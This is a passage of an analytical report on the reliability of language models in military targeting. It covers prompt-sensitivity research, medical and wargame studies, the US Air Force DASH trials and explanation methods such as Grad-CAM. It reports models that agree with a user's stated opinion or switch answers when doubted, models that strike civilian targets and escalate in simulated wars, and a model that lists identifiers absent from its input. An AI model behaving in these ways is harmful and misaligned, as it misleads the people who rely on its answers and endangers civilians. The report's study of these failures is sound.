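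Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.02 and the model gives "warehouse" a probability of 40 per cent. If the lists for two wordings are 5 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which keeps the probability between about 36 and 44 per cent. If they are 70 units apart, the limit is 1.4, and the probability could fall to about 10 per cent.

Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grows as the prompts pass through a language model. In Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, it rose from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. By contrast, most layers of an image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together. The language model's gradient shrank in later layers, but not enough to keep the limit low.

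The answer may change little even when the limit is high. The straight-line approximation also works best when the lists are close together, but the study found them far apart, and Liu and Chu accept that the approximation may introduce errors. In an experiment that gives more direct evidence, they forced the two lists to be equal at one layer, and this consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. None of their models had more than about 4 billion parameters, so the distances may differ in the much larger models that a targeting platform would use.

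The team also tested how different kinds of change to the prompt affected one model. Typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typing error such as "lanucher" breaks a word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. An analyst typing in a hurry might therefore shift the hidden state more than a colleague who chooses different words.

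A template is the standard text around a question, such as the instructions and the option labels. In nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. In a targeting system, the people who write the template may never see the questions analysts put into it.

### Instability behind an unchanged answer

If an answer stays the same after rewording, the model may still have used the words of the question differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied this by hiding different combinations of words and recording the model's score, v, for the correct answer. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to that answer. For two words a and b, the interaction is

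I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

An interaction between words is the effect they have together beyond their separate effects. Suppose a question mentions a "decoy launcher" and the correct answer is "harmless". The model's score for that answer is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "decoy" visible, −1 with only "launcher" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 + 1 + 0 = 2.3, because "decoy" reverses the effect of "launcher". Larger groups of words also have interactions, and all the effects together add up to the model's score.

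Changes in the parts of a sum can cancel out. Effects of 3, 1 and −1 add up to 3, and so do effects of −1, 2 and 2. The model would give the same answer with the same confidence in both cases, even though every effect is different.

In one of the team's examples, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template turned its correct answer into a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In examples where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the main joint effects were still unstable, meaning that they changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

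The researchers then tested 50 open models with prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series, and almost all models further trained to follow instructions were more stable than their base versions. Adding worked examples to the prompt also improved stability, and models that use all their parameters for every token were more stable than those that use only some.

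These factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words and did little for interactions between many words, which were the least stable. That could be a problem for target identification, where the answer may depend on several conditions at once, such as whether a building is a school, whether the pupils have left and whether soldiers have moved in.

Models with less stable interactions tended to give less consistent answers. But a 60 per cent share of unstable interactions does not mean that the next rewording has a 60 per cent chance of changing the answer. The interactions are also defined to add up to the model's score, so the match does not prove that the model combines words in this way.

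### From format tests to medical questions

Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats, which is the most quoted figure on prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this research, also cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9 per cent with the worst prompt. Both results concern models that are now old. *POSIX* (2024) pointed out that developers at the time often announced new models without analysing their prompt sensitivity.

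Researchers have since reworded prompts in simulated military crises, but several of the 2026 studies come from medicine, where a changed answer could also cost a life. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, define the sensitivity of a question as

sensitivity = rewordings that change the answer / all rewordings

They also record whether any single rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Suppose a model correctly calls a building a warehouse, gives the same answer to nine of ten rewordings, and answers "barracks" to the tenth. The sensitivity is only 0.1, but an analyst who types the tenth version gets the wrong answer.

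A fair test of prompt sensitivity needs rewordings that keep the original meaning. Software that compares sentences can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. Alkaeed's team therefore generated 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions and removed those that failed an automatic check of meaning, which left 1,776. A clinician accepted 1,761 of these.

The team tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Medical training did not consistently make models more stable. Shifts in a model's confidence were only weakly associated with changes in its answers, so an analyst could not take a steady confidence score as a sign that another wording would give the same answer.

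A model can also be consistent without being accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five small models on medical questions, using five styles of prompt. Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate. Prompts that assigned a role lowered every model's accuracy on every set of questions. A hidden instruction such as "You are an experienced targeting officer" might therefore make answers less accurate, although larger models may respond differently.

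*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives a stronger warning than its figures support. Rewording the prompts lowered the share of valid responses from 98 or 99 per cent to between 93 and 95 per cent, and the models tested were old, such as GPT-3.5.

Newer models took part in a study of chest X-rays. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models an X-ray and a written report and asked whether the patient's chest was normal. They used four equivalent prompts and measured agreement between the answers by Fleiss' kappa:

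κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When researchers swapped or removed the image or the text, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. For a model that answers "abnormal" half the time, a kappa of 0.75 means that two prompts give different answers for about one X-ray in eight. In other experiments, which added irrelevant old reports, both models reached about 0.95, or about one disagreement in 40 on the same assumption. A weaker model, Janus-Pro, had kappas of 0.05 and 0.24. The two sets of experiments used different prompts and inputs, so the researchers advise against comparing them directly.

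Changing the documents had a much larger effect than changing the wording. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 18 per cent when the team replaced the written report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and by only one percentage point when they replaced the X-ray instead. Following the text is often reasonable, because it usually describes the image correctly. But a model that did the same with a target file might repeat "barracks" from an old report even if the latest photograph showed children in a playground.

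### Stable answers that disagree

The medical studies usually ran each prompt once per case. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) repeated every prompt ten times at temperature zero, on a task that resembles ranking targets. The models received a table of statistics on 127 genes and had to choose the 20 most likely to differ in activity between two kinds of tissue. One prompt asked them to consider both the size of the difference and the strength of the statistical evidence. The other told them to rank mainly by size and to use the evidence only to break ties.

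Riasat compared the resulting lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Model | Jaccard similarity between the two prompts | Genes on both lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |

Repeated runs of the same prompt gave highly stable lists, so a user who checked Gemini's list by repeating the prompt would have found nothing wrong. Another user with a similar prompt would have found a stable list with 17 different genes.

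Riasat describes the prompts as equivalent in meaning but concedes that their difference in emphasis may have changed the task. It clearly did, because a gene with a large difference and weak evidence should rank higher under the second prompt. The experiment therefore does not show how sensitive the models are to rewording alone, and some of the change in Gemini's list may have been correct.

Claude's perfect score is not reassuring, because in a separate ranking task it repeatedly listed 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table. Identical lists can also mean that a model has ignored a change in the instructions. When the lists do differ, the risk for a commander is that "by threat and evidence" and "mainly by threat" sound interchangeable in conversation but put different buildings at the top.

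### The argument that scoring exaggerates sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. Many tests looked for an exact phrase or compared the probabilities of the option letters. If the correct answer is B and a template leads the model to write "the second option", a program that looks for "B" marks the answer wrong.

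The researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with the old scoring to 0.005 with the language model judge. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable. People who checked a sample of answers largely agreed with the judge.

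Rewording a prompt can change individual answers without changing average accuracy. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test gets only questions 1 to 10 wrong with one prompt and only questions 11 to 20 wrong with another. It scores 90 per cent with both prompts, but its answers differ on 20 questions.

The human check shows such changes. For each set of questions, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73 per cent of questions overall got the same verdict every time, and only 52 per cent did on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of stability. Twelve identical verdicts are a demanding standard. If each template independently had a 2.6 per cent chance of producing an odd answer, only about 73 per cent of questions would get the same verdict every time. Even so, for more than a quarter of the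 questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

The objection applies most strongly to studies that use the probability of a single token. A model about to write "The answer is B" gives "B" a low probability as its first token, even though its answer is B. Alkaeed's team chose the most probable of five letters, and Qin's team and Liu and Chu also measured the probability of particular tokens. Some of the instability they found might therefore disappear for a user who reads the whole answer. Sclar's 76-point gap may also be partly due to how the answers were scored.

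The objection applies less to the X-ray results, because the models had only two possible answers, and it does not explain the gene-list results, because Riasat compared the lists identifier by identifier. Sadrieh's thesis also supports the distinction between averages and single cases. Across the four models he studied, the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability per example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. A prompt that works well for most buildings may therefore still fail on the one an analyst is assessing.

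### Leading questions and agreement with the user

A question can also reveal the answer the user expects. "Why is this building a command post?" assumes that it is one, and "I'm fairly sure this is a command post. Do you agree?" states the user's opinion. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user.

Part of the cause may be that in ordinary writing an explanation usually follows a "why" question. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, training on their ratings will also make the model more likely to agree with the user, whether or not the user is right.

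Alkaeed and colleagues cite an experiment by Yun and others in which models received the same clinical evidence with a question phrased positively or negatively, and the answers could contradict each other. This is evidence about framing, and a separate test is needed to see whether models agree with a user's stated opinion. An armed force could ask about the same building and documents in three ways, once neutrally, once with "I think this is a command post" and once with "I think this is a school". If the identification follows the opinion, the model is adding little information. The opinions should be arbitrary, because a real analyst may know something that is not in the documents, and a model would then be right to give the opinion some weight.

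A model's agreement is weaker evidence after a leading question than after a neutral one. Suppose that, when asked a neutral question, a model answers "command post" for 80 per cent of real command posts and 20 per cent of other buildings. An analyst who had put the probability that a building was a command post at 50 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent after getting that answer. If a leading question increased the two rates to 90 and 60 per cent, the same answer should raise the probability only to 60 per cent.

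A doubtful reply can also change the answer. Suppose a model identifies a building as a school, the analyst asks "Are you sure?", and the model switches to "command post". The analyst has gained no new evidence about the building, because the documents are the same.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a fixed template, where analysts choose the building and the type of question from a form and the software writes the prompt. This removes differences in wording between users, along with many typing errors and leading questions. But if the template works badly for a certain kind of building, every analyst will get the same wrong answer, and nobody will see the disagreement that might have exposed the error. The retrieved documents also still vary in wording. Developers can search for a better template, but Sadrieh notes that they have to repeat the search when the task changes.

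Another method corrects for bias introduced by the template. The software replaces the question with a meaningless entry such as "N/A" and records the probability the model assigns to each answer. If "barracks" gets 60 per cent and "warehouse" 40 per cent when there is no building to describe, the software can adjust later probabilities to cancel that difference. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it cannot correct a problem that arises only when the template is combined with a particular question.

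Software can reduce the effect of a prompt's wording by asking the question in several ways and taking the most common answer. If each of five wordings had an 80 per cent chance of giving the right answer and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But errors are rarely independent, because all five prompts may contain the same outdated report. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each question.

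Worked examples in the prompt can also make the answer less sensitive to wording. Qin and colleagues found that for most models the first example reduced sensitivity the most, and further examples had less effect. But the choice and order of examples can influence the answer. If every example shows a building that turned out to be military, the model may be more likely to call the next building military.

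Training for invariance tries to make the model itself less sensitive to wording. In the simplest version, developers train it on many phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that for 57 per cent of the model's parameters, at least two phrasings produced opposite changes, and that averaging these changes cancelled about a fifth of their size. He designed two methods that resolve such conflicts before each update. When he retrained all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variability per example between phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variability.

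These results come from one thesis and four models. The methods also require access to the model's parameters. An armed force that rents a commercial model usually lacks that access, so it would depend on the developer to apply the methods.

A small change in wording sometimes changes the meaning, so a model can also become too insensitive to wording. "List the buildings that soldiers occupy" and "List the buildings that soldiers may occupy" differ by one word, but the second should usually produce a longer list. Testers need pairs like this one, as well as pairs with the same meaning, to catch a model that does not respond to such differences.

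## Experiments with language models on military tasks

Most studies of prompt sensitivity use questions from quizzes, exams or medicine, but a few public experiments have given AI systems military tasks. Researchers have asked language models for advice in a simulated crisis and let them command countries in a simulated war. Air forces have tested software that matches weapons to targets or answers questions from a targeting manual.

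### Twenty answers to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American task force near Taiwan. A destroyer with a mechanical fault is trying to return to port, and the militia fires light weapons at an American helicopter. The model must recommend a response in one short paragraph, with reasons. Earlier wargame studies had models choose from a fixed list of actions, which makes answers easy to compare but excludes any other action.

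The researchers needed a way to score how much two paragraphs differ in meaning. They used BERTScore, a method in which software turns every token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. It then matches each token in one answer with the closest token in the other, in both directions, and combines the results into a similarity B between roughly 0 and 1. With 20 answers to the same prompt there are 190 pairs, and the inconsistency score is the average difference between them:

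inconsistency = (1/190) × Σ (1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)), over all pairs i < j

To find out what the numbers mean, the team had a language model alter ordinary answers in known ways.

| Change to the answer | Average inconsistency score |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.08 |
| Different order of words or sentences | 0.17 |
| Different meaning in similar wording | 0.37 |

They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. At a temperature of 1, all five models scored far higher than synonyms or changes in word order would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

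In the published examples, two answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a score of 0.25 recommend nearly the same plan. Both suggest expressing regret for deaths, opening talks and keeping the ships where they are, and they differ mainly in what they add about further engagements. In a pair from GPT-4o mini with a score of 0.72, one answer recommends sending more ships to create overwhelming force, while the other recommends moving the task force further away. A score just above the threshold may therefore reflect a harmless difference, but a score near 0.7 can mean that the answers recommend opposite actions.

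The score can also be too low. "Return fire if the boats approach" and "Hold fire if the boats approach" share nearly all their words, so they would probably get a low score, although a ship's captain would treat them as opposite orders.

Some variation is also reasonable in an open-ended crisis. The models' answers varied less later in the scenario, after an American destroyer had fired on the militia boats and caused heavy casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer sensible options. Human advisers would disagree too, but the study had no human group, so it cannot show whether the models were less consistent than a military staff.

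### Rewording compared with temperature

The researchers then varied the temperature and the prompt for the four OpenAI models. They left out Claude because it used a different temperature scale and its developer did not guarantee identical answers at a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature made the answers more consistent, but even at 0.2 they differed more than texts with the same meaning should.

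To test rewording, the team wrote two equivalent alternatives to each bullet point in the prompt and randomly combined the versions into 20 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once at temperature zero. Rewording alone caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 did with a single prompt, except in GPT-4, where it caused less. Two officers who describe the same crisis in their own words may therefore get different advice even at temperature zero. The team did not repeat any prompt, so rounding may explain part of the inconsistency.

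The abstract contains a stronger claim, that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does for most models. The results support this only for a second set of prompts with larger changes. These prompts covered five crises, including one between Greece and Turkey over Cypriot waters. They also varied which side the model advised, and whether it was an adviser or an automated decision-maker whose orders were final. With these prompts, inconsistency matched that of temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8 for three models, and 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

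Shrivastava and colleagues assumed that all these prompts called for the same decision, though they concede that models may use what they know about the different settings. This assumption is hard to accept because an adviser to China should often recommend something different from an adviser to the United States, and Greece cannot send an American carrier group. Some of the inconsistency they measured therefore probably came from models appropriately adapting their advice to the country.

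The study tested models from 2023 and 2024. It showed that their military advice depended on how the prompt was worded, even at a temperature of zero, but its scores cannot be assumed to hold for the models that armed forces use in 2026.

### Civilian targets in a simulated war

Consistent advice can still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models choose when they command a side in a simulated war. In each simulation, one model played six imaginary countries over 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose up to three of 30 possible actions for each country, then received a summary of what all the countries had done. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each completed 30 simulations, with 10 set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

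Half of the available actions were strikes, with five each against military, civilian and dual-use targets, the last of which serve both civilian and military purposes. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks in the previous ten years.

| Dual-use target | Expected casualties | Civilian target | Expected casualties |
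|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge on a supply route | 5 | Commercial airport | 64 |
| Telecom relay | 6 | Refugee camp | 86 |
| Power facility | 10 | Religious gathering | 100 |
| Port | 19 | Hospital | 210 |
| Railway station | 30 | Residential city | 221 |

All three models chose some civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
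|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries with three actions each in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions in total. If the countries used all of them, civilian strikes made up about 1.4 per cent of Llama's actions and 0.4 per cent of Gemini's. This difference was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly from either model's. The choice of region had no significant effect on civilian strikes.

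Drinkall also averaged the expected casualties over all dual-use and civilian strikes. This average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have made the models look more restrained. The average can mislead, because additional strikes can lower it while adding to the total expected casualties. A model that attacks one hospital has an average of 210. If it also attacks 20 bridges, the average falls to about 15, although the total rises to 310.

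The simulation can show that models behave differently under identical conditions and sometimes choose actions labelled as having civilian targets, but not how often they would choose such actions in a real headquarters. Drinkall accepts that offering so many strike options may have encouraged violence, and notes that the study did little testing of other prompts and had no human players for comparison. The models were also acting as governments, some with hostile aims, which is a different task from advising an officer.

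The labels in the simulation were also always correct. Targeting staff are unlikely to see "civilian hospital" on a target list and more likely to receive a file that wrongly describes a hospital as a command post. A model that never chose a civilian target in this simulation could still repeat that mistake.

### Steering a model with a short instruction

Users can influence how aggressively a model acts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) adapted a wargame from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter had Mistral-7B, a small open model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, and ran ten simulations for every setting. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

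| Setting | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Added instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A low temperature probably helped because it suppresses unlikely choices. It makes a model more cautious only when the model's most likely action is already cautious. Suppose a model gives a nuclear attack a probability of 5 per cent and peace talks 95 per cent at a temperature of 1. The attack then adds 3 points to the expected score. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability falls to about 0.3 per cent and it adds less than 0.2 points. If the attack instead had a probability of 95 per cent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature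 to 0.5 would make it almost certain.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion because it comes from one model choosing from a fixed list of actions. They argue that Mistral-7B was a hard test because its developers had done less to prevent harmful outputs, but a larger model may respond differently to the same instruction. They also acknowledge that the score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, which means a model that surrendered to every threat would have scored very well.

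These results are compatible with the instability in the Taiwan experiment, because Elbaum and Panter measured only the average level of escalation. A user could shift that average with a sentence and still be unable to predict the model's specific recommendation. The model might recommend a withdrawal in one run and a ceasefire in the next, and both would count as successful steering.

The original prompt had about 1,800 words and each addition fewer than 50, yet the most effective addition cut the average score by more than half. A model that responds this strongly to a short instruction may also respond to a sentence added for another reason, such as a line in a retrieved report about the enemy's past brutality. The size of the response is also hard to predict. Advice drawn from research on escalation had a much smaller effect than a plain request to consider de-escalation.

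This makes the instruction worth using if testers check whether it still works when they reword the rest of the prompt. Elbaum and Panter did not report such a check.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested planning software against its own crews in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Public accounts do not establish which tools used language models.

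Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the project, said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times as many options per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

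The software proposed an infrared weapon for use in cloud because it did not account for the weather. This omission differs from a hallucination in the usual sense because every statement in the plan may be true. It can also be harder to find, since a reviewer has to notice what is missing. The general blamed the short development time and expected later versions to include factors like the weather.

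The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews. One tool produced valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The two accounts are compatible if the crews' plans often had faults. However, the 90 per cent figure is an estimate for problems where the developers already knew what had gone wrong, and new problems might expose other omissions.

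The eight seconds also exclude the time a person needs to check the options. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the ten, checking alone would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews needed to write three plans. The time saved in a real operation therefore depends on how many options someone has to read.

The next trial, DASH 3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel, favoured the machines much more. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for plans by people, who took about 19 minutes. The organisers watched for hallucinations and reported none.

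Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems under time pressure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people partly forgot them, while the best software retained them in full. The company behind the 97 per cent result had also converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could process. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

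The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general, so luck could have inflated the winner's score. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85 per cent of the time and judges assessed 30 plans from each, there would be a 29 per cent chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right, a score of about 97 per cent or higher. But luck of this kind could not plausibly account for a gap as wide as 97 to 48, so the best software probably did have a real advantage over the crews on those tasks.

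Two features of DASH 3 limit what it can show about targeting. The simulation did not fully include weather, which organisers added by hand as events such as closed airfields. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not establish that developers had solved the problem of using the infrared weapon in cloud. A plan could also count as tactically valid with the wrong target, for example if it had the right aircraft, fuel and weapon but analysts had mistaken a school for a barracks.

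The Air Force has continued the trials. After a larger one in May 2026, Ohlund said that decisions were again much faster but that the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). In the most recent trial, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes that trial's results mainly in terms of workload, cooperation between the services and faster purchasing.

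### An offline model with a targeting manual

Intelligence analysts often work on networks without an internet connection, so they cannot use the largest commercial models. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system for such conditions that runs small language models on a laptop and retrieves passages from a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars, antennas and command posts. Four image analysts and the system answered ten multiple-choice questions on the manual's basic content.

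Three of the four analysts got all ten questions right, and the fourth got eight. The system, using Qwen2.5-14B, also got eight. The researchers describe this as matching the human score, but it matches only the lowest of the four, and the analysts averaged 9.5. With only ten questions, the result is also very uncertain. A system with a long-run accuracy of 60 per cent would get at least eight right in about one test out of six.

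The system finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When the prompt also asked for a justification of two to four lines, which a reviewer would need to check the reasoning, the system took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst's 15 minutes.

Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, got five of the ten questions right when prompted for justifications and seven when not. The two larger models scored eight with either prompt. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification led the smaller model to a wrong answer. But the temperature also changed, from 0.3 to 0, and a difference of two questions could be chance, so the cause can't be determined from this test.

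The design could also make answers vary over time. When a user rejects an answer and leaves a comment, the software can add the comment to later prompts as a rule, with up to 15 rules per prompt. In one case, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and soon got them. Even a rule about format can affect the answers, and an analyst who repeats a question a month later may unknowingly be using a different prompt.

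The analysts have not yet used the system in their work. In this first test, they wrote a target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7. The researchers plan to have them repeat the task with the system.

### What no public experiment has measured

No public experiment appears to have measured how often a language model nominates the wrong target when it works from real intelligence. The Taiwan study had no correct answer to compare the models' output with, so it could not count errors. In the two wargames, the models did not have to work out what a target was. The Air Force's crews and software started from targets or problems that the organisers had defined. The Brazilian questions tested knowledge of antennas, not the ability to identify a particular site.

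The effect of wording on target identification is also unknown. A useful test would need cases where the truth is known, several equivalent prompts for each case, and repeated runs of every prompt. For example, testers could ask a model about 200 buildings whose use inspectors have since confirmed, using five wordings and running each one ten times. The 10,000 answers would show whether the model's errors are mainly random, caused by the wording, or repeated every time.

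DASH-2 compared crews with and without the software, but the published results also omit how many of the flawed options crews accepted and how often they rejected a good one. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the error rate of the plans that would have gone to a commander.

None of the experiments that name their models tested Grok, which the Pentagon says is used in Maven. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, since they hold the confirmed cases and target files that outside researchers lack.

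## What explanations of a model's output can and cannot show

When software labels a vehicle under trees as a missile launcher, the analyst checking the label will want to know why, because a label based on the launch tube deserves more trust than one based on the trees.

Some models are simple enough for anyone to follow, such as the rule "a wheeled vehicle with a tube longer than eight metres is a launcher". A neural network has millions of numerical settings, so developers usually offer a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for one output after the network has produced it. Researchers can also study a network's internal workings by measuring or changing the numbers it computes between input and output.

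### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) states that a faithful explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person.

Suppose most launchers in the training photographs stood beside a tree line, and the network now labels the vehicle a launcher mainly because of the trees. An explanation that points to the tube is unfaithful, but the analyst will probably accept it because it is plausible. An explanation that points to the trees is faithful and more useful, even though it looks absurd, because it shows that the label is based on poor evidence.

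Networks learn such shortcuts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network that read chest X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines how much the recognition of vehicles in radar images relies on the background.

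A label can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. The network may rely on the tube, as it should, but the tube may be a drainpipe on a decoy.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without describing how the model computed them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule based on race can match scores that the software computed without using race. Similarly, a simple model might reproduce most of a militant score from men's home districts even though the software used their phone contacts.

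### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses a late layer of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly some pattern appears at each place. The software first works out how much the launcher score S would change with a small change in each cell of feature map k, and averages this over the map's Z cells to get a weight:

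αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat at cell (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose there are three feature maps.

| Pattern | Weight | Strength at the vehicle | Strength at the tree line | Heat at the vehicle | Heat at the tree line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tube | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
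| Wheels | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trees | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The software stretches the grid of totals over the photograph, so the vehicle appears bright and the tree line fainter. The analyst learns that the tree line raised the launcher score, and so has a reason to look for a photograph of the vehicle in the open.

The analyst cannot tell from the map what the network detected in the vehicle, because real feature maps have no names and the colours show only the totals. A timber lorry carrying a long log might produce the same map. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, and criticises researchers who publish maps only for the correct label. An analyst should therefore ask for the "fuel truck" map as well. If it highlights the same places, neither map explains why the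 network scored "launcher" higher. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what such maps are for, and points out that the usual measures of their quality leave out questions that contrast two labels.

### Attribution scores

Feature attribution assigns each part of the input a numerical share of the model's score. For example, software might hide the tube, the trees or both, and record the model's score for "launcher" each time.

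| Visible | Launcher score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Trees only | 0.5 |
| Tube only | 1 |
| Both | 4 |

One method, SHAP, approximates the Shapley value, which is the average of what a part adds across every order in which the parts could appear. The tube adds 1 if it appears first and 3.5 if it appears second, so its share is 2.25. The trees add 0.5 if they appear first and 3 if they appear second, so their share is 1.75.

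Integrated gradients instead fades the image in from a blank baseline x̄ and adds up the score's sensitivity to each pixel along the way:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + a(x − x̄))/∂x da

If the tube (t) and the trees (r) fade in together from 0 to 1 and the score is t + 0.5r + 2.5tr, this method also gives the tube 2.25 and the trees 1.75.

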